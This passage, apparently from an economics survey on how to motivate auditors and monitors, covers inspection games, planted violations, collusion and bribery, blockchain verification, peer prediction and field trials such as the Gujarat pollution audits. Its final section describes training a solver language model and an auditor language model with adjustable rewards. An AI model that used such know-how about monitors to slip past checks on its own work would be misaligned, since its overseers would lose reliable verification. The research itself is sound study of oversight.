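A flat fee does not appear in this formula. Suppose the authority pays the auditor 2 for every clean report, whatever the auditor concludes, and nothing else depends on the result. Then b = 0. A check costs 1 and earns nothing, so the auditor signs all the reports without checking any. All 200 owners over the limit lie, and the authority pays 2,000 for 1,000 signatures that carry no information. Doubling the fee would not change this. A flat fee can work only if the auditor also stands to gain or lose in some other way, such as through damages, the loss of a licence,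 or the results of a test with planted violations.

The table compares several arrangements for the same 1,000 factories, assuming that auditors don't take bribes.

| Auditor's pay | b | Owners over the limit who lie | Undetected lies, share of all cases | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 0 | 100% | 20% | No effort |
| 2 for a clean opinion, nothing otherwise | −2 | 100% | 20% | Leniency |
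| 10 for each proven misreport | 10 | 44% | 7.1% | False alarms |
| 10 for each proven misreport, but exposure loses future fees of 6 | 4 | 100% | 20% | Leniency |
| Flat fee, and damages of 50 with a 20% chance for each missed misreport | 10 | 44% | 7.1% | Excessive caution |
| A stake worth 10 less if the auditor misses a misreport | 10 | 44% | 7.1% | Loss of independence |

The fourth row shows that the hope of repeat business can stop a reward from motivating the auditor to check. Checking is worthwhile only if b is at least c/q, which is 5 in this example, and losing the client reduces b from 10 to 4.

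Paying auditors for findings encourages false alarms if they can exaggerate or invent evidence. It also lets them extort honest owners by threatening to report a false finding. Rewards large enough to stop bribery make that threat more credible. Henke, in *Essays on Corruption and Enforcement*, shows that, because of the risk of extortion, a principal may do best to allow some bribery.

Liability gives the auditor the same reason to check as the bonus of 10, but requires a larger upfront fee. The auditor spends 178 on checks and expects to pay 711 in damages for the 71 missed lies, so it won't take the job for less than 889. If the authority receives the damages, its net cost is again 178. But the auditor must be able to pay the damages. If limited liability caps them at 20, b falls to 4 and the auditor stops checking. Auditors who fear lawsuits may also refuse to approve true reports.

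Giving the auditor a stake in the factory helps only if the stake's value depends on the truth rather than on the auditor's opinion. An auditor who already owns shares may lose money by exposing a violation, which encourages leniency. Iossa and Legros avoid this by letting the auditor check first and then decide whether to buy a stake.

### When the firm writes the auditor's contract

So far the authority has set the auditor's pay, but firms often hire their own auditors to reassure outsiders. Thoman (1990), in *An Equilibrium Analysis of Optimal Audit Contracts*, studied firms whose financial reports affect the interest rates they pay. When fees can depend on the auditor's report, the best contract is rarely a flat fee. It sometimes pays more for a favourable report and sometimes more for an unfavourable one.

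A firm might show confidence in its accounts by offering to pay the auditor more for an unfavourable report. Suppose the fee is 5 for a favourable report and 20 for an unfavourable one. A safe firm with a 10 per cent chance of an unfavourable report expects to pay 6.50, while a risky firm with a 60 per cent chance expects to pay 14. The contract costs the risky firm more, so offering it can signal that a firm is safe. Thoman notes that in some cases the contract shifts the costs of signalling from low-risk firms to high-risk ones rather than motivating the auditor.

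Thoman also found a reason for the law to require flat fees. In some circumstances, no equilibrium has informative audits if fees may depend on the report, but audits can be informative if the law bans such fees. This is consistent with the emissions example, where a flat fee leads to no checking, because the ban works by limiting what firms can signal through their contracts. The auditor still needs some other reason to work.

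Fee rules may achieve less if auditors can change what they disclose. Pollrich and Strausz (*The Irrelevance of Fee Structures for Certification*, 2024) study a certifier who sells information about product quality. In their standard model, restrictions on fees don't reduce the certifier's profit or the efficiency of trade, because the certifier can fully offset them by changing the disclosure rule. A regulator that bans extra pay for clean opinions may therefore also need to specify what the auditor must publish.

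Even an honest certifier may prefer to test less than it could. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) shows that a monopoly certifier can inform buyers in two ways. It can offer sellers a menu of certificates and let their choices reveal what they already know, or it can test the product to produce new evidence. The most profitable of the efficient menus reveals as much as possible of what sellers know but restricts the new evidence. The certifier finds testing less attractive because it can keep all the value created by revealing sellers' knowledge.

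## How can anyone make sure that the auditor did the work?

Bonuses, damages and stakes reward an auditor for exposing real misreports, so they stop working once everyone reports honestly. A principal can get around this by planting false reports for the auditor to find, or by having someone else repeat part of the auditor's work.

### Taking money from the till

Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposed a contract that pays a monitor for reporting something the principal already knows. In the working paper, Rahman (2010) introduces the idea with Ann, a restaurant owner who has no time to count the till and hires Bob to count it each night and tell her whether it matches the bills. Like an auditor, Bob cannot prove what he found, so neither a flat wage nor a bonus for giving a particular answer would make him count.

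Ann can solve this by secretly taking money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on all other nights only if he reports a match. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

Unlike a bonus for findings, this contract works even when Bob has no proof, because Ann compares his answer with what she did. But Bob loses his wage if he discovers a real theft on a night when Ann took nothing. If Bob can prove the theft, Ann can pay him for that too.

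### Robinson and Friday

Rahman's main example has a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson. Working costs Friday 1, and monitoring costs Robinson 1. With probability p, the principal tells Friday to shirk, and otherwise tells him to work, without telling Robinson which. With probability s, the principal also asks Robinson to monitor. Monitoring shows Robinson whether Friday worked. Robinson's pay then depends on whether his report matches Friday's instruction.

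| Friday's instruction | Robinson reports work | Robinson reports shirking |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1/(1 − p) | 0 |
| Shirk | 0 | 1/p |

If Robinson monitors, he always gives the right answer and earns

(1 − p) × 1/(1 − p) + p × 1/p = 2

on average, which leaves him 1 after his cost. If he guesses, either answer earns him 1 on average and costs nothing. He is therefore willing to monitor, and slightly higher pay would make him prefer it. Friday receives 1/s if he was told to work and Robinson monitors him and reports that he worked. This happens with probability s when he works, so his average pay of 1 just covers his cost.

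With p = 0.1 and s = 0.2, Robinson earns 1.11 for correctly reporting work and 10 for correctly reporting shirking, and Friday earns 5 if Robinson monitors him. Half of Robinson's average pay of 2 is a reward for not guessing. The principal doesn't need to pay this reward if it can fine Robinson. It can pay him 10 for correctly reporting shirking and nothing for correctly reporting work, and fine him 1.11 for a false accusation. Guessing either "work" or "shirking" then earns him nothing on average, and his average pay for monitoring just covers the cost of doing it.

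Ideally, Friday would always work and Robinson would never have to monitor. No contract can achieve this, because Friday would shirk if nobody ever monitored him. But the principal can get as close to this ideal as it likes by making p and s very small, which Rahman calls *virtual enforcement*. Rarer tests require larger payments, so if the principal tells Friday to shirk only once in 1,000 times, Robinson must earn 1,000 for noticing.

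Rahman proves that a principal can get arbitrarily close to an outcome, whatever the preferences of the people involved, if and only if every way of disobeying the principal's instructions is detectable. A way of disobeying is detectable if it would change the probability of some report in at least one situation that the principal could bring about. In Rahman's example, Robinson can monitor Friday's work. Friday's shirking can't be detected while Robinson rests, but Robinson would notice it if he monitored, so it is enough for him to monitor occasionally. The condition fails if Friday can make solitaire always look like work to Robinson, and if Friday also prefers solitaire to work, no contract will make him work.

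### How many false reports to plant

In the emissions example, suppose all the owners report honestly, and the authority secretly adds false clean reports from invented factories. The auditor earns the usual bonus b for exposing one. As with real lies, checking is worthwhile only if at least c/b of the clean reports are false. The planted reports must therefore make up at least 10 per cent of all clean reports if the bonus is 10, or 1 per cent if it is 100.

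To reach 10 per cent, the authority has to add 89 plants to the 800 true clean reports. This equals the number of lies in the equilibrium without plants, because the auditor doesn't care who wrote a false report. If the authority plants 40 false reports, the owners' lies fall to 49. Each plant replaces one real lie and hides no actual pollution.

With slightly more than 89 plants, the auditor wants to check every clean report, although checking a fifth of the true ones is enough to keep owners honest. The authority can avoid the extra checks by sending the auditor a random sample of 160 true clean reports, mixed with the 160c/(b − c) plants needed to make them worth checking. A contract can specify the sample size, even though it can't specify the auditor's effort.

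| Bonus for a finding | Plants per year | Reports the auditor checks | Bonuses paid per year, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 178 | 178 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 162 | 162 |
| 1,000 | 0.16, or one every six years | 160 | 160 |

If the sample is slightly larger than a fifth, no owner gains by lying. As the bonus grows, the cost approaches the 160 that the authority would pay if it could promise the checks. A bonus of 100 without plants also cost 162, but it left eight owners lying.

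### Covert tests in practice

Rahman compares Bob to airport inspectors who watch suitcases pass through an X-ray machine, since only they know whether they are paying attention. The American Transportation Security Administration tests them covertly by adding images of bombs to their screens or smuggling weapons through checkpoints.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, set up a special investigations unit in 2005. The unit's staff smuggled nuclear materials across the border to test patrols. They also filed complaints about unfair labour practices to see how officials handled them, and obtained Medicare billing numbers without the proper documents. These operations were designed to expose weaknesses in agencies, which is different from paying individual inspectors by results.

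A test motivates an inspector only if passing it is worth enough. Suppose one bag in 500 contains a test image. If skipping a proper look is worth c per bag to an inspector, passing the test must be worth at least 500c. An agency that tests rarely and merely sends a failing inspector on a refresher course may learn how bad its screening is without improving it.

Companies use similar methods. Retailers send mystery shoppers to their own stores, and tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, sometimes include images whose quality is already known.

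### What limits planted violations

Rare tests rely on large payments, and *limited liability* caps what either side can be made to pay. If the auditor can gain or lose at most 10 on a single report, at least one report in ten has to be a plant. Rahman shows that with caps on both rewards and penalties, virtual enforcement achieves nothing beyond what the principal could enforce exactly. The principal then has to accept the closest outcome the caps allow.

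Auditors may also learn to recognise planted cases. If invented factories have no reports from earlier years, an auditor can pick them out, collect the bonuses and sign everything else without reading it. A planted case also tests only for faults that the principal thought of. An inspector who has learned to recognise the stored bomb images could still miss a new kind of bomb.

Planting a violation for the auditor to find can do harm. When the principal tells Friday to shirk, it loses his output for the day. Rahman suggests asking Friday instead for something harmless that Robinson can observe, such as changing the colour of his socks. But a harmless plant may test less. An image of a bomb endangers nobody but tests only the person watching the screen, whereas a smuggled weapon tests the whole checkpoint.

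Collusion is harder to deal with. Friday can tell Robinson what instructions Friday received, and then neither has to make any effort. Rahman proposes payments that remove Friday's reason to tell Robinson the truth, but if only the two of them are involved, nothing can stop Robinson from buying the information. An authority that invents whole factories avoids this problem, because no owner knows which reports are false.

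Bribery can still defeat the test. When an owner offers a bribe, the auditor learns that the report is not a plant, so a corrupt auditor can expose every plant and take bribes from every real liar to keep quiet. To prevent this, the authority would have to plant bribes as well. According to Rahman, American police departments did something like this by setting up fake gambling operations to see whether officers would offer to protect them for money.

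Ortner and Chassang (2017), in *Making Corruption Harder*, suggest making bribes harder to negotiate by keeping each monitor's pay secret and partly random. Suppose auditors always notice a lie, and that lying gains the owner 10 but costs 50 if the auditor reports it. If every auditor expects to lose 10 in wages by hiding a lie, the owner has to pay a bribe of at least 10, which uses up the whole gain. The authority could instead secretly set this loss at 2 for four auditors in five and at 10 for the fifth. An owner who offers slightly more than 2 can then expect

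10 − 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 50 = −1.6,

while an offer slightly above 10 always works but leaves no profit. Lying still doesn't pay, although the average loss that auditors must face falls from 10 to 3.6.

In a simple case, Ortner and Chassang find that randomizing monitors' pay can cut the cost of deterrence by more than half. It can backfire if some monitors are already more reluctant than others to take bribes and the people bribing them can't tell which.

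### The verifier's dilemma

Computer scientists met the same problem in blockchains, which are public records that many computers maintain together without a central authority. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2019) describes how this problem, which researchers call the *verifier's dilemma*, arose in the Ethereum network. Computers called miners raced to add the next block of transactions and earn a reward. They were also supposed to check each other's blocks for free, but a miner who spent time on a long check fell behind in the race.

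*It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) states a theorem about verifiers who can report only "success" or "fail". If honest work always passes and checking costs something, no system of payments has an equilibrium in which the prover (whoever did the work) is always honest and the verifiers always check.

The proof extends the earlier argument about bonuses for findings to any payment that depends on the reports. If the prover is honest, a verifier who checks always reports "success". A verifier who skips the check can send the same report and receive the same pay without the effort of checking. The theorem still allows mixed equilibria like the one in the emissions example.

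Teutsch and Reitwießner designed a system called Truebit, in which a customer pays a *solver* to do a long calculation and anyone may check the answer. In about one task in 1,000, the system forces the solver to submit a wrong answer, and a verifier who spots it wins a jackpot. Under the c/b rule, the jackpot has to be at least 1,000 times the cost of a check.

Much of the design keeps these forced errors unpredictable. Before knowing whether an error is due, the solver commits to both a right and a wrong answer. A random draw then determines which one to submit, but verifiers can't see the result until they have decided whether to challenge. The solver also shares in the jackpot, so it loses money if it tells others about a forced error and has a reason to make the wrong answer look convincing.

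The jackpot also creates incentives for fraud. Solvers could submit wrong answers on purpose and then challenge themselves, so they must put down a deposit larger than the expected jackpot. Verifiers could claim a prize several times under different names, so the total payout halves with each additional challenger. But this rule lets an attacker wipe out a jackpot by challenging a hundred times, which could drive honest verifiers away before the attacker submits a false result. To prevent this, Teutsch and Reitwießner propose that verifiers choose tasks at random. If tasks have five honest verifiers on average, the chance that a given task has none is below 1 per cent. They estimate that users would have to pay a verification tax of 5 to 50 times the cost of the calculation.

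Koch and Reitwießner (2018) later proposed a version without forced errors in *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit*. They objected that rare jackpots make a verifier's income hard to predict and encourage verifiers to form pools to share the risk. Their version pays at least two randomly chosen solvers to do the same calculation, and each must give evidence of having done it independently. If two solvers are chosen, an attacker who controls a sixth of all solvers would fill both places less than 3 per cent of the time. Koch and Reitwießner concede that lazy pools may be more dangerous in their version, and think only experience can show which design is better.

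Unlike most audits, a calculation lets the verifier prove that they did the work. *VeriLLM* (2025), a system for checking the output of language models that run on other people's computers, makes verifiers lock in a record of their own calculation before they learn which parts they must reveal. A verifier who skipped the work has almost no chance of producing the right parts. Checking a factory's records involves judgement and leaves no comparable evidence that the auditor did the work.

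### Paying checkers to agree

When nobody can say for certain which answer is right, *peer prediction* methods pay people according to how their reports compare with other people's. Paying for agreement alone isn't enough, because verifiers who all report "success" without looking also agree.

Zhao and colleagues combine peer prediction with planted features called flags. In their numerical example, half of the stages of a calculation contain one of two kinds of flag, and each verifier examines half of the stages. Two verifiers who both report no flag earn 2.1 each, and two who report the same flag earn 6.5 each. A verifier who misses a flag that the other one found loses 7.2. If the other verifier is honest, a verifier who does the work and reports truthfully can expect to gain at least 0.2 after costs, while one who guesses can expect to lose at least 0.2. This holds as long as fewer than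 about 4.5 per cent of the proofs are dishonest. Verifiers could still collude by having one of them do the check and share the result, though the check would still get done.

If faults are common enough, comparing reports can work without planting any faults. Bohren and Kravitz (2013), in *Incentives for Spot Market Labor When Output is Unverifiable*, consider a website that hires online workers to screen images, 5 per cent of which are obscene. Looking at an image costs a worker $0.02. The website gives each image to two workers and pays them only if they agree. A lazy worker who approves everything disagrees with a careful one only 5 per cent of the time, so the wage per image has to be at least $0.02/0.05 = $0.40. With two workers, each image then costs the website $0.80.

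The website can reduce this to just under $0.10 by giving each worker ten images, having a second worker repeat only some of them, and paying nothing for the whole batch if the two disagree on any image. Bohren and Kravitz show that this is cheaper than planting images with known answers. Suppose two workers screen ten images each. The website gets 16 new images screened if each batch includes two planted images, and 18 for the same pay if the batches instead share two images.

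However, the method depends on real faults being common enough. If only one image in 1,000 were obscene, the wage in the two-worker scheme would rise to $20 per image. Both workers could also approve everything without looking, in which case they would always agree and always get paid. Overlapping work therefore suits tasks such as image screening, but an audit of mostly honest reports needs planted faults.

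### Reviewing the auditor's work

In companies' financial audits, reviewers recheck some of the auditor's work afterwards (a *back-check*), and planted errors are rare. Gao and colleagues ask whether the reviewer should commit to a level of checking in advance or decide how much to check after seeing the auditor's opinion.

In the model, half of all investment projects are bad, and the firm always presents its project as good. The auditor's effort β is the probability of recognising a bad project, and the reviewer's effort a is the probability of catching a mistaken clean opinion. If the reviewer catches one, the project stops and the auditor incurs a penalty.

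For example, suppose a bad project loses investors 80, the penalty is also 80, and the two efforts cost 50β² and 50a². The auditor's best effort is then β = 0.4a, because a more thorough reviewer makes mistakes more dangerous. A reviewer without commitment chooses

a = 0.8 × (the probability that the clean opinion is wrong).

This recreates the original problem one level up, since a careful auditor gives the reviewer less reason to check. Some checking continues because some projects are always bad and the first bit of effort is almost no burden.

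A reviewer who can commit will choose a higher value of a, knowing that the auditor will respond. A reviewer who relies on judgement has the advantage of experience, since peer reviewers are usually practising auditors and may notice that something is wrong. Suppose this experience sometimes reveals the truth and otherwise nothing.

| Reviewer | Auditor's effort | Mistakes the reviewer catches | Bad projects that go ahead, share of all projects | Average cost to investors |
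|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement, never knows the truth | 15% | 37% | 26.9% | 27.8 |
| Judgement, knows it 10% of the time | 16% | 41% | 24.8% | 26.6 |
| Commitment | 19% | 48% | 21.2% | 27.2 |
| Judgement, always knows the truth | 32% | 80% | 6.8% | 16.3 |

The last column adds the losses from bad projects to the cost of verification. Gao and colleagues prove that investors prefer judgement if and only if the reviewer's information is good enough. With these numbers, the reviewer needs to know the truth only about 5 per cent of the time. But judgement lets fewer bad projects through only if the reviewer knows the truth more than about 27 per cent of the time. Between these two levels, investors prefer judgement because it saves money on checks, even though more bad projects go ahead.

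Committing in advance becomes more attractive when verification is expensive or when auditors respond strongly to penalties. The model also implies that if penalties for auditors rise, reviewers who use judgement should check less, because they trust the auditors more, while inspectors who commit in advance should check more. Researchers could test this prediction.

Gao and colleagues note that auditors may go easy on colleagues in peer review, but their comparison leaves this out. In their model, the firm also never changes its behaviour, so better audits can't make its reports more honest.

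### Does the chain of checkers end?

A reviewer can be as lazy as an auditor. Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the reviewer represents investors and so has a reason to prevent their losses. A salaried inspector doesn't lose money when a bad project goes ahead, so someone may have to check the inspector, and someone else may have to check that person.

In Bohren and Kravitz's model, workers check each other, so every monitor is also monitored. They find that this costs less than hiring specialised monitors.

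Rahman argues that some shortcuts don't need monitoring. If a shortcut would change Bob's reports in some situation, Ann can occasionally create that situation and withhold his wage when he gets it wrong. A shortcut that would never change his reports, whatever anyone did, is harmless. Ann has no reason to object if Bob weighs the coins instead of counting them, as long as he always gets the same total. The same reasoning applies to any shortcut he takes while weighing them, and the chain of shortcuts ends because he has only a limited number of ways to do the job.

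This assumes that Ann can create every situation that would expose a harmful shortcut. If she only takes banknotes, Bob can learn to count only banknotes, and he will miss a waiter who steals coins. In theory she can prevent this by sometimes taking coins too, but only if she thinks of it.

Rahman also assumes that the principal keeps its promises. An emissions authority that has promised 18 plants a year could save 178 in bonuses by not planting any, and the auditor would go on checking until it grew suspicious at finding nothing. Rahman shows that with a second worker, the payments can be arranged to cancel out among the workers and the monitor, so the principal gains nothing by lying about its instructions. An authority that pays its auditor directly could instead leave a sealed list of plants with a third party at the start of the year and open it at the end. Its promise would then be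 about a list that a court can read, rather than about effort, which no court can verify.

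## What happens when people, firms and trained models play these games?

The inspection game predicts that a larger fine for lying doesn't reduce lying, and that a larger reward for catching liars doesn't raise the share of reports the auditor checks. Both predictions, which most people would find odd, require each side to respond to the other side's payoffs instead of its own. The sociologist Heiko Rauhut tested this in a laboratory experiment in which people could steal from each other.

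### Thieves and inspectors in the laboratory

Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, divided 196 people into potential thieves and inspectors. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, describe the design. Participants at the University of Leipzig first earned money in a quiz, then kept one role for 30 rounds. In each round, the computer formed new groups of two potential thieves and two inspectors. Each potential thief could take money from the other, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each inspector could pay 5 points to find out whether one particular person had stolen, and earned 10 for catching a theft. A thief who was caught lost 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half.

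An inspection covers its cost if the chance of finding a theft is at least 5/10, so the model predicts a theft rate of 50 per cent with either fine. Stealing breaks even when the chance of an inspection equals the gain divided by the fine. The model therefore predicts an inspection rate of 5/6, or 83 per cent, with the small fine and 5/25, or 20 per cent, with the large one.

The larger fine should have cut inspections by 63 percentage points and left theft unchanged. In an analysis Rauhut presented in 2006, it cut inspections by only 15 points and theft by 21. Half of the sessions began with the large fine and half with the small one, so the order of the fines doesn't explain the result.

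The potential thieves responded fairly sensibly to how often inspectors checked. With the large fine, inspectors checked more often than the predicted 20 per cent, so stealing lost money on average and people stole less than half the time. With the small fine, inspectors checked less often than the predicted 83 per cent, so stealing paid and people stole more. The main departure from the model seems to be that inspectors adjusted their checking too little when the fine changed.

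Rauhut and Junker compared these results with simulations of players who misjudged what others were doing or decided partly at random. They concluded that people do both, and that punishment deters crime because people are not perfectly rational.

The result may also depend on how long people played. Tsebelis accepted that a larger fine deters offenders until inspectors notice that they are catching fewer of them, so 15 rounds at each fine may have been too few. Rauhut found that people learned slowly in this game. The inspectors also had little money at stake. A point was worth 10 cents to a potential thief but 2 cents to an inspector, so an unnecessary inspection cost the inspector 10 cents. Professional auditors with more to lose might adjust faster.

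In a later experiment with 200 people, Rauhut changed the inspectors' incentives instead of the fine. The model predicts that a stronger incentive to inspect will reduce theft without changing how often inspectors check. Theft fell, but inspections also rose. This suggests that people respond to the other side's payoffs, as the model predicts, but also to their own.

In both experiments, the authority did better than the theory predicts. In the emissions example, doubling the finding bonus cuts the lying rate from 44 to 21 per cent, while the auditor still checks 20 per cent of clean reports. If real auditors responded by checking 25 per cent, lying would become unprofitable and might fall further, at least for a time.

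Agarwal and colleagues read the laboratory evidence the same way. They cite Rauhut's experiments and one by Nosenzo, Offerman, Sefton and van der Veen on bonuses and fines, and conclude that offenders respond to penalties more than the mixed equilibrium predicts.

Laboratory experiments have also compared fines for shirking with bonuses for good work. The two were equally effective when employers could use them only after an inspection, but bonuses worked better when employers could also use them without inspecting. A principal that lacks evidence may therefore do better to reward people than to punish them, although a regulated factory may not respond to generosity as workers do.

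The inspectors in Rauhut's experiments chose only whether to check, and a check always revealed any theft. The results are therefore better evidence of how often people check than of how carefully they do it.

### Employees who don't cheat

Other experiments took place in ordinary workplaces. Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, varied how closely a company monitored the staff of its telephone call centres. They were testing the idea that employees are "rational cheaters", who shirk whenever they expect to gain more than they lose. The experiment was double-blind, and employees did their usual work under their usual managers.

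A significant fraction of the employees cheated more when monitoring fell, but a substantial proportion did not respond at all. The difference was related to how well employees thought the company treated them. Nagin and colleagues also looked at employees with good prospects elsewhere, who had less to fear from dismissal. These employees did not increase their shirking more than others when monitoring fell, although the theory suggests they should have.

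The employees who never responded resemble the habitual compliers in the tax compliance game, where more honesty leads the authority to audit less. Honesty couldn't reduce monitoring in the call-centre experiment, because the experimenters set the amount of monitoring. The experiment shows that when monitoring is fixed, the amount of cheating depends partly on how many people are willing to cheat, and a good employer may be able to influence that number.

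### Taxpayers with and without independent records

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven and colleagues, 2011) measured tax evasion among more than 40,000 taxpayers in Denmark. For the study, the tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

The audits found almost no evasion on income that employers, banks or others had also reported to the tax authority, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. Past audits and threatening letters both led people to declare more of the income that only they reported, but had no effect on how much they declared of the rest.

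This fits the models' prediction that people lie less when checking takes less effort. A computer can compare a taxpayer's salary with the employer's figure with almost no effort, so the authority can check every return. Nobody has to decide whether a particular return is worth an inspector's time, which removes much of the commitment problem. However, the audits counted only the evasion that inspectors detected. They may have missed cash income that left no trace, and if so, the true gap in evasion between the two kinds of income was even larger.

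### Environmental audits in Gujarat

The Danish authority did its own auditing. The most informative trial of hired auditors took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. The High Court there had introduced environmental audits in 1996 because government inspections weren't enforcing pollution standards. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different way of organising these audits, and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

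Under the existing system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons of the year, measured the pollution and reported to the regulator. Under the formal rules, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. The regulator could close a factory that submitted no audit.

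Even the auditors did not trust the reports. Before the trial, auditors and factories said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). The factories that kept the old system said they paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. At these prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

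The trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles. Duflo and colleagues randomly selected 233 for the new system and left 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of an audit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the factory.
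- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks.

For each pollutant, the accuracy score was

(auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of back-check readings.

The researchers averaged the scores for water and air pollutants separately, then took the mean of the two. The differences can be positive or negative, so random errors tend to cancel out, while consistent understatement does not. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed at 45,000.

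### What the auditors and factories did

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked a sample of factories under the old system, without using the results to judge the auditors. The table compares the two sets of readings for particulates, the soot and other particles in boiler smoke.

| Particulate readings under the old system | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
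| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Between 75 and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |

Auditors were apparently inventing readings that were low enough to pass but not low enough to attract attention. They also reported fewer very low readings than the back-checks found, so some clean factories were made to look dirtier than they were. This suggests that some auditors hadn't measured anything. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit.

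The reform cut these false readings by about 80 per cent. Some remained, since 39 per cent of the particulate reports under the new system still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and their reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show a reading within the limit at factories under the new system. Better auditors choosing to join the new system therefore doesn't explain the improvement. When Duflo and colleagues compared these firms' readings directly with back-checks, the estimate was in the same direction but less certain, because they had far fewer observations.

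The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower among factories under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the estimated change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is because the regulator was much more likely to punish extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits therefore gave the worst polluters a reason to clean up, but factories slightly over the limit had little to fear from an accurate report.

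The average reduction depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the reduction fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because those factories had long records of violations and other samples from them were also far above average.

### Which parts of the reform worked

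The trial tested all four parts together, so its randomisation can't show how much each contributed. Accuracy pay is the easiest to separate because it began a year later. Reported pollution under the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations just as accuracy pay began. There was no such jump under the old system. This is good evidence that accuracy pay helped, but something else could have changed at the same time.

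The evidence that the back-checks had a separate effect is weaker. After an auditor was back-checked at a factory under the old system, the auditor's reports on factories under that system became more accurate, presumably because the auditor had realised that checks could happen there too.

The trial did not separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and higher pay. Duflo and colleagues argue that higher pay alone would have achieved little, because auditors could have kept the money or passed some of it back to the factories. They also argue that back-checks would have been weak without random assignment, because auditors would still have wanted a reputation for leniency to attract clients. Both arguments are plausible, but the trial didn't test them.

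Accuracy pay probably wasn't the auditors' only motive. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per audit than not measuring at all, but the difference between the best and worst pay was only 17,500 rupees. Auditors would therefore have had a financial reason to invent every reading, unless they also feared losing future work or their certification. Reports had already improved in the first year, when inaccurate auditors still received full pay.

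In the finding bonus b = w + dL − R, random assignment and central payment reduced R, the income an auditor loses by exposing a client. Back-checks raised d, the chance that a false report comes to light, and accuracy pay raised L, the auditor's loss if it does.

Paying for accuracy also avoids the main weakness of paying for violations, because an auditor whose factories are all within the limit still has to measure the pollution to match the back-check. Rahman's restaurant owner had to take money from the till to make the right answer unpredictable, but Duflo and colleagues point out that pollution already varies at random. So the regulator didn't need to plant violations.

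As with the image screeners, comparing answers would work less well for rare faults if auditors only had to answer yes or no. The Gujarat auditors had to report exact concentrations, which are much harder to guess.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, based mostly on uncertain estimates of the damage done by pollution. The trial lasted only two years, and they warn that the effect could fade if the colleges doing the back-checks began to collude with the auditors. About 30 per cent of the factories submitted no audit in a typical year under either system, and the dirtiest ones may have been especially likely not to submit one.

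### Inspections of American audit firms

American financial auditing has a permanent system of back-checks, in which the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects audit firms. The system covers the whole industry, so similar auditors who escape inspection are hard to find. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, found a comparison group abroad. Many foreign companies list their shares in the United States but use auditors at home, and some governments refused to let the board inspect those auditors.

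After inspections began, auditors whom the board could inspect issued more warnings that a client might fail, and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, than auditors it could not inspect. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their profits. The two groups of auditors had not differed in these ways before.

These results support the prediction that auditors work harder when someone may review their work. They are weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide, because countries that refused inspections may have differed in other ways that changed over the same period. The increase in warnings could also reflect caution, since auditors who fear a review can protect themselves by warning about doubtful clients without investigating them any further. The fall in signs of manipulated profits is harder to explain this way.

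### Training a solver and an auditor together

In the game between two AI models described earlier, the equilibrium formula for good behaviour follows the c/b rule if false alarms cost nothing, because the share of bad answers then equals the cost of an audit divided by the reward for a catch. The other half of the equilibrium is the probability of an audit:

(solver's gain from misbehaving) / (reward for a good verdict − payment after a bad one).

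Agarwal and colleagues tested whether changing the rewards during training could do better than leaving them fixed.

The experimenters used two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small language model for programming. One copy, the solver, either wrote code for a problem or declined to answer. The other, the auditor, read the code and either wrote a test meant to expose a bug or stayed silent. They then ran the code on the problem's own tests to check whether it was correct.

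Training took place over 80 rounds. Before each one, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards, generally favouring sets that had scored well or that it had rarely tried. The score reflected what a user might want from the two models together:

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct code, no false alarm | 1 |
| Wrong code, caught | 0.5 |
| Solver declines to answer | 0.1 |
| Correct code, false alarm | −0.3 |
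| Wrong code, missed | −1 |

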